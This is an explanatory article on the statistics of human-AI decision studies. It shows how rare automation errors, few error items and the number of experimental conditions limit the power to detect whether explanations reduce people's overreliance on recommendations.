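# Why user studies of explanations struggle to detect performance differences when automation errors are rare

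## What these studies measure and how few errors participants see

Automated systems often make a recommendation and leave the decision to a person. A radiologist may read a mammogram alongside the output of a detection program, and an administrator may use software to help decide who receives unemployment benefits. The recommendation can be a label, a plan or a numerical estimate. Some designers add an explanation, which is information about how or why the system reached its recommendation. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, usually call this transparency. They hope that seeing some of the reasoning will help people accept the recommendation when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

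Many experiments have tested that hope, and their results conflict, partly because participants see few errors. Researchers usually most want to know what people do with wrong recommendations, but a good system seldom makes them.

### One trial, four outcomes

An experiment on uninhabited vehicles shows the usual procedure. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 undergraduates to pick the better of two vehicles for each of 200 missions. Each mission was one trial, meaning one case to decide. Participants saw a map with the two vehicles, their travel times, fuel consumption and visibility to outsiders, and symbols for conditions such as rain that would change those figures. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A. Participants had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, and then learned whether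 the program and their own decision had been right.

In 100 of the trials, participants saw only how much weight the program gave to each property of the vehicles. In the other 100, they also saw graphs of how it had calculated the scores and which conditions it had taken into account. The study's main result is a comparison of participants' decisions between these two experimental conditions.

Other studies vary this design. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) showed online workers a maze with four possible exits. The system named one exit, and in the explanation condition it also highlighted a path there. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave each participant eight factual claims with a system's verdict on each, and asked them to choose "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research".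 The researchers had first planned to ask whether each claim was true, but in pilot sessions people often read the evidence and ignored the system, so their answers revealed little about whether they relied on it.

Any study that infers acceptance from a matching answer can count participants as accepting advice they ignored. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked participants to name the occupation of the person in a short biography, and counted every answer that matched the system's prediction as agreement. A participant who ignores the system but misreads the biography in the same way counts as having agreed with it. Guessing also adds false agreement. Someone choosing at random between two options will match half of all wrong recommendations, but with four maze exits to choose from will match only a quarter, which is one reason Vasconcelos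 and colleagues used mazes. A common remedy is to have participants answer alone first, then show them the recommendation and let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance and classed 20 as using a sequential procedure.

However the researchers record the response, every trial ends in one of four ways.

| | Participant accepts | Participant rejects |
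|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct acceptance | Wrongful rejection |
| Recommendation is wrong (an error trial) | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Two rates summarise participants' mistakes. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a participant accepts, so someone who accepts eight out of ten has a rate of 80%. The wrongful rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations that a participant rejects. A person who accepts everything has an overreliance rate of 100% and a wrongful rejection rate of zero, and a person who rejects everything has the reverse. Neither person is telling good recommendations from bad, so researchers who report only one rate can mistake a general shift towards trust or suspicion for better judgement.

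Different fields use different terms for the same two mistakes. Raees and Papangelis call them over-reliance and under-reliance. Tatasciore and colleagues call them misuse and disuse, and report the complementary rates, which are the hit rate (the share of correct recommendations that participants accept) and the correct rejection rate (the share of wrong recommendations that they reject).

One similar-sounding measure has a different denominator, and it behaves very differently when errors are rare. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge answers that a language model had given to hard science problems. They defined false trust as the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. Write *r* for reliability, the share of recommendations that are correct, *o* for the overreliance rate and *w* for the wrongful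 rejection rate. Then

false trust = (1 − *r*)*o* / [(1 − *r*)*o* + *r*(1 − *w*)].

A participant who accepts 60% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones has a false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) of 40% when half the answers are wrong, but only about 3% when 5% are wrong. Palod and colleagues anticipated this problem, reasoning that with a near-perfect system, every type of explanation would appear to work well whether or not anyone was evaluating the answers. The overreliance rate avoids this distortion because its denominator contains only error trials, but there may be very few of those trials to calculate it from.

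### Why the error trials matter most

A participant who accepts every recommendation is already right whenever the system is right, so explanations can improve their performance only on trials where the system is wrong. Real participants are not quite so compliant, but the closer they come to accepting everything, the more any benefit from explanations depends on those error trials.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the recommendation. Someone checking a proposed exit from a maze has to solve the maze unless the explanation highlights a path. They can then trace the path and look for another exit only if it runs through a wall, which saves their effort for the mazes on which the system has failed. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their materials so that every wrong recommendation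 in the explanation condition came with a path that crossed a wall.

The graph in the vehicle task contained a similar clue. When the Recommender had overlooked a relevant condition, the symbol for that condition was missing, and when it had miscalculated, the graph showed the wrong value. Tatasciore and colleagues also put harmless mistakes of this kind into 10% of the trials with correct recommendations, because otherwise participants could have rejected Plan A at the first sign of a mistake.

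This expectation doesn't always hold. An explanation can also persuade someone who doubts a correct recommendation to accept it. In the vehicle experiment, the benefit came from this effect, and people rejected wrong advice as often as before. Many explanations also give people nothing they can check. The most common kind in the studies Fok and Weld surveyed lists the features that most influenced a prediction, which describes the system's process but doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Such an explanation might simply make people more inclined to agree. That would lower the wrongful rejection rate and raise the overreliance rate, so the harm, like the expected benefit, would appear on the error trials.

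### Counting the errors

If a participant completes *N* trials with a system of reliability *r*, the expected number of error trials is

*k* = *N*(1 − *r*).

Suppose a study has 120 trials and a system that is right 95% of the time. Each participant then responds to *k* = 120 × 0.05 = 6 wrong recommendations and 114 correct ones. At 99% reliability, the same 120 trials would contain 1.2 errors on average.

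These are averages, and if errors fall at random, as they would in ordinary use, some participants will see fewer. Each recommendation is right with probability *r*, so if errors are independent, the chance that all *N* are right is *r* to the power *N*. With 20 trials at 95% reliability, that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% it is 82%. Twenty trials is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues list earlier studies of overreliance that used between 20 and 50. A participant who sees no errors has no overreliance rate, because it would be zero divided by zero. If a researcher leaves the errors to chance, about a third of the participants at 95% reliability, or four fifths at 99%, could therefore contribute nothing to the main comparison.

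This is less of a problem in longer studies, though the number of errors still varies by chance between participants. In the 120-trial example, only about two people in a thousand would see no errors, but about 6% would see two or fewer and about 8% would see ten or more. Rates for those who saw two or fewer would be very coarse, and those who saw ten or more would have reason to think the system worse than it is.

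Many researchers therefore fix the number of errors in advance. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) drew each participant's cases at random from a larger set but held the number of errors constant, so that everyone saw the same accuracy. In the maze study's easy and medium conditions, 6 of the 30 test recommendations were wrong. These errors came at random positions and were spread evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice a pattern. Mazes in the hard condition took longer, so the researchers halved the number of mazes, which at the same reliability leaves three errors per person.

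Zhang and colleagues also controlled when errors appeared, dividing 50 biographies into ten blocks of five with one wrong prediction in each block. They used a real statistical model that was right on 86% of its test data, but their selection of biographies lowered the accuracy participants saw to 80%. Palod and colleagues gave each person eight problems, four with wrong answers, and kept four of the eight identical for everyone so that differences in difficulty would not be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

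Showing every participant the same number of errors makes participants comparable, but it doesn't make errors more frequent. A study that reproduces the error rate of a 95% reliable system still includes only six errors in 120 trials.

Across studies of automated aids, with or without explanations, the number of errors participants see varies widely. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) had 100 people match artillery units to enemy targets in a simulated command-and-control task, with a program suggesting each match. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) studied an aid that tells a ship's navigator which way to turn to avoid a collision. At the low end, in *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) had 73 people supervise three automated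 search feeds that failed only twice, once by missing a target and once by raising a false alarm.

| Task | Study | Trials per participant | Error trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, easy and medium | Vasconcelos and colleagues | 30 | 6 |
| Biographies | Zhang and colleagues | 50 | 10 |
| Command and control | Parasuraman and colleagues | 200 | 40 |
| Vehicle selection | Tatasciore and colleagues | 100 in each condition | 25 in each condition |
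| Ship turns, first experiment | Pharmer and colleagues | 32 | 4 |
| Ship turns, second experiment | Pharmer and colleagues | 32 | 8 |
| Judging language-model answers | Palod and colleagues | 8 | 4 |
| Supervising near-perfect automation | Foroughi and colleagues | 40 minutes of monitoring | 2 |

All of these systems except the last are wrong far more often than a highly reliable system would be. Reliability was 80% in the maze, biography and command-and-control tasks, 75% in the vehicle task, and 50% for the language-model answers. The first ship experiment came closest to the running example, at 87.5%, and gave each participant four wrong turns to react to. If the systems had been 99% reliable, the 200 command-and-control trials would have contained two errors, and the average participant would have seen fewer than one error in the 30 mazes or the 50 biographies.

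Researchers choose these accuracy rates largely to make the experiment workable. Tatasciore and colleagues wanted a system that was more than 70% reliable, a level above which people become more likely to rely on automation, but that still erred often enough to give "enough data points for statistical power". The trauma specialists in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used a simulated aid that was right 75% of the time, so that there would be enough wrong recommendations to measure overreliance but not so many that the clinicians would stop trusting it. Vasconcelos and colleagues set theirs at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests, so that neither deferring to the system nor ignoring it would be obviously better. Pharmer and colleagues describe their choice as somewhat arbitrary.

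### Statistical significance and power

To see what "enough data points for statistical power" means, suppose 100 people do the task with explanations and another 100 without. The two groups' overreliance rates will differ a little even if the explanation does nothing, because of chance and differences between people. A significance test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect. When that probability falls below a threshold, usually 0.05, researchers call the difference statistically significant. As *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* notes, a researcher who uses the 0.05 threshold accepts a 5% risk, on each test of an ineffective treatment, of reporting an effect that does not exist.

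Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. *Small Samples, Big Problems, Statistical Tests in Nematology Research Need Power*, a primer for biologists who study roundworms, defines it as one minus the probability of a false negative. By convention, researchers plan studies to have 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a difference of that size.

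A study's power depends on the size of the effect. The same experiment may be almost certain to detect a fall in overreliance from 60% to 20% but quite likely to miss a fall from 60% to 50%. If its power for the smaller fall is 30%, and the explanation does produce that fall, about seven in ten such experiments will find no significant difference.

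## Why few errors leave little statistical power

Researchers often judge explanations by accuracy, the share of all trials on which the participant's final decision is correct. If the system is wrong on six of a participant's trials and right on the other 114, even a large fall in overreliance barely changes accuracy. The overreliance rate reflects the full fall because it uses only the error trials, but each participant's rate is then based on only a few responses, and sometimes the whole study includes only a few items on which the system is wrong.

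### Accuracy dilutes the effect

Correct acceptances and correct rejections both count towards accuracy. With *r* for reliability, *w* for the wrongful rejection rate and *o* for the overreliance rate, as before,

accuracy = *r*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *o*).

Suppose an explanation cuts overreliance from 60% to 30%, a very large effect, without changing how often participants reject correct recommendations. If the automation is 95% reliable, this raises participants' accuracy by 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. If they reject 5% of correct recommendations, their accuracy goes from 92.25% to 93.75%.

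The gain disappears if participants also become slightly more suspicious of correct recommendations. Because 95% of recommendations are correct, a rise in the wrongful rejection rate of 0.015 / 0.95, or 1.6 percentage points, returns accuracy to its starting level. In a 120-trial session, participants would on average catch 1.8 more of the six errors and reject 1.8 more of the 114 correct recommendations.

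| Reliability | Gain in accuracy when overreliance falls from 60% to 30% | Rise in wrongful rejection rate that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 points | 30 points |
| 75% | 7.5 points | 10 points |
| 80% | 6 points | 7.5 points |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 99% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) splits accuracy in the same way and works out how far it can vary. If a system is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its recommendations, they reach 100% accuracy by accepting exactly the correct ones. If they accept every wrong one and reject as many correct ones, their accuracy falls to 40%. For any given rate of acceptance, the gap between the best and worst possible accuracy is at most 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the system's reliability. That is 60 points at 70% reliability but only 10 points at 95%,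 so good and bad judgement produce increasingly similar accuracy as the system improves.

Accuracy can also rise when judgement has not improved. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if people cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, each extra percentage point of acceptance raises accuracy by 2*r* − 1 points on average, where *r* is the system's reliability. At 95% reliability, the gain is 0.9 points. An explanation that raised acceptance of correct and wrong recommendations alike by 1.7 points would therefore improve accuracy as much as one that halved overreliance.

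Something similar happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings, with recommendations that were right 75% of the time. One group saw only the recommendations. Another also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications, with a written explanation of each. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second.

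The second group did better because they accepted more correct recommendations (77.4% against 67.8%), although they rejected fewer wrong ones (35.4% against 43.8%). With the system 75% reliable, they gained 0.75 × 9.6 = 7.2 points on correct recommendations and lost 0.25 × 8.4 = 2.1 points on wrong ones. If people behaved the same way with a 95% reliable system, accuracy would rise by 8.7 points, after a loss of only 0.4 points from poorer error detection. Raees and Papangelis likewise warn that people who simply comply with an accurate system perform well without relying on it appropriately.

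The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong recommendation is enough to be right. That holds when there are only two options, as in the car and vehicle tasks. In other tasks, the participant must also supply the right answer. Write *c* for the chance that someone who rejects a wrong recommendation then answers correctly. The formula becomes

accuracy = *r*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *o*)*c*.

The possible gain is multiplied by *c*, while wrongly rejecting a correct answer lowers accuracy as much as before. In a maze with four exits, a participant who rejects the system's exit still has three to choose from. If they guess, they are right a third of the time, so *c* is one third, and halving overreliance from 60% to 30% at 95% reliability adds only half a point of accuracy. For a participant who solves the maze, *c* is close to one. An explanation may lead people to reject an answer without helping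 them find a better one. The additional rejections then improve accuracy less than the ones people made without the explanation. Researchers who record acceptance separately from the final answer can at least see whether participants caught the error.

### Each person's score is mostly chance

Comparing overreliance rates directly removes the dilution, but each person's rate is hard to measure. With two error trials, a participant can score only 0, 50 or 100%. Someone who would accept half of all wrong recommendations in the long run has a one-in-four chance of scoring 0% and the same chance of scoring 100%. With six error trials, scores move in steps of about 17 percentage points, and the same person still has an 11% chance of accepting at most one wrong recommendation.

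This noise adds to the real differences between people. Let *p* be a group's mean overreliance rate, *t* the variance between people's true rates, and *k* the number of error trials each person completes. Then

variance of a score = *t* + (*p*(1 − *p*) − *t*)/*k*.

The formula adds two sources of variation. People's true rates differ, which contributes *t*. The score of a person with true rate *x* also varies by chance, with variance *x*(1 − *x*)/*k*. Averaged over everyone, *x*(1 − *x*) equals *p*(1 − *p*) − *t*, because the average of *x*² is *p*² + *t*. More error trials shrink only the chance part. With a single error trial, the two *t* terms cancel and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), however much people differ.

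Suppose an explanation lowers overreliance from 50% to 35%, and *t* is 0.04 in both groups. The standard deviation of people's true rates is then 20 points. If each person has two error trials, the variance of a score is

- without the explanation: 0.04 + (0.25 − 0.04)/2 = 0.145
- with the explanation: 0.04 + (0.2275 − 0.04)/2 = 0.134.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × (sum of the two variances) / (difference between the groups)².

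The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. An observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 0.05 threshold, and the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for 80% of studies to get a significant result. Here *n* = 7.85 × 0.279 / 0.15² ≈ 97.3, so the study needs 98 people per group. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

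| Error trials per person | Total trials per person at 95% reliability | People per group for 80% power | Power with 50 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 167 | 34% |
| 2 | 40 | 98 | 52% |
| 6 | 120 | 52 | 79% |
| 20 | 400 | 35 | 92% |

A 15-point fall is a substantial effect. Detecting a smaller one takes far more people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. If overreliance fell by half as much, from 50% to 42.5%, a study with six error trials per person would need about 208 people per group instead of 52.

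By the same formula, a study needs far more people to detect a change in overreliance through overall accuracy than by comparing overreliance rates directly. Consider again an explanation that halves overreliance from 60% to 30%, with six error trials in 120. A researcher comparing overreliance rates would need only about 13 people per group. Comparing accuracy instead means detecting a 1.5-point difference among people who also vary in how often they reject correct recommendations. If these wrongful rejection rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and vary independently of overreliance, the study needs about 195 people per group. The 114 trials without errors add more noise than information about overreliance, but researchers still need them to measure the wrongful rejection rate.

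The car experiment could reliably detect much smaller differences in accuracy than in overreliance. Mishra and colleagues calculated that comparing the 120 people who saw explanations with the 120 who did not gave them 80% power to detect a 3.7-point difference in accuracy. But each participant saw only about four wrong recommendations. Even if all participants had the same true overreliance rate, four responses each would give 80% power only for differences of about 9 points or more. The observed difference in overreliance was 2.3 points, which was not significant.

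The accuracy scores in Mishra and colleagues' study also show how chance variation can swamp real differences. The scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 points. If every participant had a 64% chance of being right on each of 16 trials, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 12 points. The researchers therefore estimated that true accuracy hardly varied between participants. Participants may still have differed in overreliance, because a trusting person loses accuracy on wrong recommendations but regains some of it on correct ones.

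### Trading participants against trials

Researchers can increase power by recruiting more participants or by giving each one more trials. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) proposes plotting the number of participants against the number of trials each completes, with contours joining the combinations that give the same power. A researcher can then look along the 80% contour for a feasible study.

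The shape of the contour depends on where the variation comes from. If researchers are comparing people's heights, measuring each person 50 times is pointless because one measurement is already accurate, so only adding more people will help. If single measurements are noisy, extra trials can replace participants. Baker and colleagues use a more general form of the variance formula above, variance between people plus variance within a person divided by *k*.

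They then tested the idea on existing data from eight kinds of experiment by repeatedly drawing random subsets of participants and trials and calculating the power of each subset. In every data set, responses varied more within people than between them. In an attention task where a misleading cue slowed responses by 51 milliseconds on average, a researcher could reach high power with either more than 20 people doing fewer than ten trials each or eight people doing more than 50 each.

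The data set closest to an overreliance study came from a gambling task in which 504 people each drew 100 cards from four decks, two of which paid better overall. Each draw counts as a good or bad choice, as does accepting or rejecting a recommendation. People chose the better decks 54% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from 50% with 80% power required about 400 people with five trials each, or about 200 people with 40 trials each. Increasing the number of trials from 40 to 100 made little further difference.

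Extra error trials help less and less because they cannot remove the differences between people. In the overreliance example, chance and real differences between people contribute equally to the variance at about five error trials per person. By 20 error trials, real differences account for almost 80% of it. Even with unlimited error trials, the study would need 28 people per group, only seven fewer than with 20 error trials. Many studies of explanations have between four and ten errors per person, a range in which extra error trials make more difference. Over that range, the number of people needed in the example falls from 63 per group to 42.

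Where the curve flattens depends on *t*. If people's true rates had a standard deviation of 30 points instead of 20, going from one error trial to 20 would reduce the number of people needed per group only from 167 to 68. If everyone had the same true rate, the same increase in trials would reduce it to nine. Baker and colleagues advise against using the variances in their data sets to plan other experiments, so a researcher needs an estimate of *t* for their own task, or a range of plausible values.

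The University of Geneva's *Sample size* (2026), a newsletter by the statistician Ben Meuleman, reaches a similar conclusion by simulating comparisons between two groups. With 20 people in each group and uncorrelated responses, averaging four trials per person gave more than twice the power of a single trial. When responses from the same person correlated at 0.8, extra trials hardly helped, because they mostly repeated the information from the first. Most of the gain came from the first few trials, and it levelled off around the sixth or seventh. In the overreliance example, the correlation between two of a person's responses is *t* / [*p*(1 − *p*)], or 0.04/0.25 = 0.16 in the group without explanations, so averaging helps a good deal.

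When only one trial in 20 is an error trial, however, going from two error trials per person to 20 reduces the whole sample from 196 people to 70 but raises the number of trials each person completes from 40 to 400. The total number of trials rises from 7,840 to 28,000. If recruiting is cheap, as it often is online, testing many people on a few error trials each will usually cost less than testing a few people on many. Specialists are harder to recruit, so a researcher studying them may have to ask each one to complete more trials.

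Both the formula and the contours assume that trials are much alike. But in the gambling task, people favoured the worse decks for roughly the first 20 draws and learned to prefer the better ones later. When Baker and colleagues kept the trials in their original order, power was high over the first 40 trials, when people were choosing badly. It fell almost to zero around trial 60 as early bad choices and later good ones cancelled out, then recovered to 80% by about trial 80 with the full sample. Participants who change how they treat recommendations during a session could produce a similar cancellation.

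G*Power, a popular program for calculating sample sizes, has no field for how many trials go into each person's average, as the University of Geneva newsletter notes. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), an experiment on how people use a system that breaks a complex task into steps, used G*Power to calculate its sample size. The inputs were a default effect size, four conditions, 80% power and a significance threshold made stricter because the study tested several hypotheses. The program returned 230 people, and it would have returned the same number whether each participant saw one wrong recommendation or 50.

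A default effect size hides the problem because it is standardised. For two groups, the usual version is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation of people's scores, and that standard deviation depends on *k*. The same fall in overreliance from 50% to 35% is a standardised effect of 0.31 with one error trial per person, 0.40 with two, 0.55 with six and 0.67 with 20. A researcher who plans for a "medium" effect of 0.5 is therefore making an unstated assumption about the number of errors. With two error trials per person, the effect would be smaller than assumed even though the explanation reduced overreliance by 15 percentage points.

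### Few errors can also mean few items

Error trials also differ in the case, or item, they show, which the calculations so far have left out. An explanation may expose the mistake in one item and make the mistake in another look reasonable. If all participants see the same two wrong recommendations, the study measures the explanation's average effect on those two. Researchers usually want to know its effect on the system's errors in general, and two items are a very small sample of those errors.

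Psychologists have the same problem when they ask people to respond to words or faces. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) showed that when all participants respond to the same sample of items, adding participants usually raises power only up to a ceiling, which can be low if there are few items. A later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017), extended the analysis to a wide range of designs.

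The ceiling follows from the standard error. Suppose the explanation's true effect differs from item to item with standard deviation *s*, and the study uses *m* different error items. With *n* people in each group,

(standard error)² ≈ (sum of the two score variances)/*n* + *s*²/*m*.

Recruiting more people shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, which comes from chance in which items the study included.

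An explanation might lower overreliance by 15 points on average, with an effect that varies across items with a standard deviation of 15 points. On some items it would have no effect or increase overreliance, and on others it would lower overreliance by 30 points or more. If every participant sees the same two error items, the standard error cannot fall below 15/√2 = 10.6 points. The true effect is then at most 1.41 standard errors from zero, while significance requires 1.96, so power stays below 30% even with a million participants. With ten items, the minimum standard error is 15/√10 = 4.7 points and the maximum power rises to about 89%.

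These ceilings are too high because they assume that the researcher knows how much the effect varies across items. In practice, the researcher must estimate that variation from the same few items, and the significance test has to account for the uncertainty in that estimate. The method that Judd and colleagues use does this, which lowers the ceilings to roughly 9% with two items and 80% with ten. If the effect varied less, with a known standard deviation of 5 points across items, even two items would allow power of about 99%.

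A researcher can avoid the ceiling by averaging each person's responses and ignoring differences between items, but the result then applies only to the items in the study. Applying it to errors in general produces false positives. Suppose an explanation has an average effect of zero but helps on some items and harms on others, again with a standard deviation of 15 points. With two shared error items and 98 people per group, an analysis that ignored item differences would yield a significant effect about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 500 people per group, the rate would rise to about two thirds, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the explanation's effect on those two items. Judd and colleagues suspect that this mistake explains many failures to replicate psychological findings. They recommend mixed models, which estimate variation across people and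 across items together.

One comparison in the car experiment was limited in this way. Participants rejected 46.5% of wrong recommendations when the system's assessments of the photographs and specifications disagreed, and 31.2% when they agreed. The roughly 960 responses to wrong recommendations concerned only 16 car listings, eight of each kind, and some listings were much easier to judge than others. When Mishra and colleagues compared the listings rather than the individual responses, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.086), and they described the evidence as weak. A test that treated the responses as independent would have put the difference at nearly five standard errors, well beyond any usual threshold for significance.

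That comparison was especially vulnerable to variation between items because the two kinds of recommendation involved different cars. Comparisons between explanation conditions usually show the same items with and without the explanation, so an item that is hard for everyone lowers performance in both conditions, and its difficulty largely cancels out. The only item variation that then lowers the ceiling on power is variation in the explanation's effect. Using different items in each condition would make variation in difficulty lower the ceiling too. Judd and colleagues illustrate that design with a medium-sized effect. Their formula gives a ceiling of only about 20% with eight items that account for 30% of the variation in responses, and close to 100% with 32 items that account for 10%.

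Choosing more uniform items can raise the limit on statistical power. The impossible paths in the maze study all ran through a wall, which probably made the explanation's effect more consistent from maze to maze. However, the results then apply to errors that an explanation exposes in that way, and may not extend to errors for which it looks convincing.

The other way is to use more items without showing each participant more of them. Suppose the researcher collects 40 error items, each with a wrong recommendation, and gives each participant two of them at random. The item term in the standard error falls from *s*²/2 to about *s*²/40, because the group averages now cover 40 items. The next table applies this to the 15-point effect that varies by 15 points across items, with two error trials per person.

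| Different error items in the study | Power with 98 people per group | Ceiling with unlimited participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 29% |
| 10 | 56% | 89% |
| 40 | 73% | over 99% |

The earlier calculation gave 80% power for 98 people per group because it ignored variation between items. With that variation included, power would be 24% if everyone saw the same two errors. Drawing each person's two errors from a pool of 40 would recover most of the lost power without adding trials.

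Judd and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 30 people each respond to 15 items. The study needs 15 items in total if everyone shares one set, but 450 if each person gets a separate set. They show that separate sets always give more power for the same number of responses per person. If 450 items are too many to prepare, they suggest dividing participants into groups and giving each group a different set. Three groups of ten people would need 45 items. As a rule of thumb, if people and items contribute similar amounts of variation, enlarging the smaller sample increases power more. A study with 300 participants and ten items gains far more power from ten extra items than from ten extra participants.

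Drawing items separately for each participant makes individual scores less comparable and adds some noise, since one person may get two obvious errors while another gets two subtle ones. Researchers can keep these differences from biasing the comparison by using the same pool in every condition and balancing how often each item appears.

Building the pool takes more work when the system is more accurate. A system that is right 95% of the time must process about 800 cases to produce 40 natural errors, and one that is right 99% of the time must process about 4,000. Someone also has to establish the correct answer for each case to know which recommendations were wrong.

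## How the number of conditions divides the evidence

Every condition in an experiment needs its own error trials. In the running example, each participant sees six wrong recommendations. If everyone goes through every condition, each person sees three errors per condition when there are two conditions, two when there are three, and one when there are six. A researcher can instead assign each person to a single condition, where they respond to all six errors, but each condition then has fewer people. With 100 participants, two conditions have 50 people each, three have about 33, and six have about 17.

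Within-subjects and between-subjects designs both split the same 600 responses to wrong recommendations across conditions, so each condition gets 300 responses if there are two conditions and 100 if there are six. The designs differ in whether the researcher compares people with themselves or with other people, and that choice matters less when errors are rare.

### Comparing people with themselves

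Suppose a study has two conditions and *n* people in total, each with *k* error trials. As before, *t* is the variance between people's true overreliance rates. The trial-to-trial variance is *w*, which is *p*(1 − *p*) − *t* in the earlier formula for one person's score. We assume that *t* and *w* are about the same in both conditions.

In a between-participant design, each group has *n*/2 people, and each person's score has variance *t* + *w*/*k*. The variance of a group's average is that figure divided by *n*/2. The two groups are independent, so their variances add:

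variance of the difference (between participants) = 4*w*/(*kn*) + 4*t*/*n*.

In a within-participant design, each person has *k*/2 error trials in each condition. Luck gives each of their two scores a variance of 2*w*/*k*, and the difference between the scores a variance of 4*w*/*k*. A trusting person is trusting in both conditions, so their general tendency to accept recommendations cancels out. Averaging over *n* people gives

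variance of the difference (within participants) = 4*w*/(*kn*).

The within-participant design removes 4*t*/*n* and leaves the other term unchanged. The between-participant design therefore needs 1 + *kt*/*w* times as many people for the same power, and this ratio falls towards one as *k* falls. The next table uses the earlier example, in which an explanation lowers overreliance from 50% to 35% and true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points.

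| Error trials per person | People in all, within participants | People in all, between participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 139 | 196 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 47 | 104 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 14 | 70 | 5.0 |

Comparing participants with themselves offers less of an advantage when automation errors are rare, because scores based on few errors depend mostly on luck, which the comparison doesn't cancel out. If each participant encounters only one error, the comparison is impossible.

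Researchers nevertheless tend to recruit far fewer people for within-participant studies. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) gives a median of 98 participants for between-participant studies and 40 for within-participant ones. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey in which about 30% of the papers used a within-participant design, notes the same tendency. In the example above, a within-participant study with 40 people provides as much evidence as a between-participant study with 98 only if each person sees about seven errors. With two errors each, the within-participant study would need 70 people.

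The vehicle experiment compared conditions both within and between participants. Tatasciore and colleagues showed all 131 participants both levels of transparency. They also told 67 of them, on every trial, whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice, and told the other 64 nothing about its confidence. Judging from the spread of scores they report, the comparison of transparency levels had 80% power to detect a change of about three points in the correct rejection rate, if transparency affected everyone about equally. The comparison of the two groups used the same people and the same 50 errors per person, but had 80% power only for a difference of about nine points.

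Transparency raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 85% to 91% in the group without confidence information and from 87% to 91% in the group with it. Correct rejections of wrong recommendations went from 72% to 73% in both groups. Sensitivity (*d′*), which combines these two rates to measure how well people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, improved from 1.79 to 2.18 without confidence information and from 1.83 to 2.13 with it. Confidence information made no overall difference to any of these measures.

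People who saw confidence labels trusted "highly confident" advice more, and the researchers had to divide the errors again by label. At each level of transparency, 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations had the lower confidence label and only five had the higher one. The standard deviation of people's correct rejection rates was 18 to 20 points over the 20 trials and 30 to 32 points over the five. People rejected 62% of the highly confident errors with low transparency and 67% with high transparency. With 67 people and five errors per condition, this comparison had 80% power only for a difference of about nine points, so it could easily have missed a real effect of five points.

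### What the within-participant design costs

A participant who has used explanations may keep checking recommendations in the same way after the explanations disappear, which shrinks the measured effect. Suppose half the participants see the explanations first and keep a fraction *c* of the 15-point benefit in the condition without them. The average difference between conditions is then 15 − 7.5*c* points. With six errors per person, the within-participant design loses its advantage once about two thirds of the benefit carries over. With two errors per person, the advantage is smaller to begin with and disappears at about one third.

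Researchers usually counterbalance the order of conditions, so that each comes first equally often. This keeps practice and tiredness from favouring one condition, but it doesn't remove carry-over between conditions, which can be stronger in one direction than in the other. Counterbalancing also constrains the number of trials. *QueryVis* (2020), which tested diagrams that help people read database queries, used a within-participant design because pilot participants had differed widely in speed and errors. Its three display modes followed a Latin square, which puts each condition in each position equally often, so the number of questions had to be a multiple of three. Similarly, six automation errors can be divided evenly among two, three or six conditions, but not among four.

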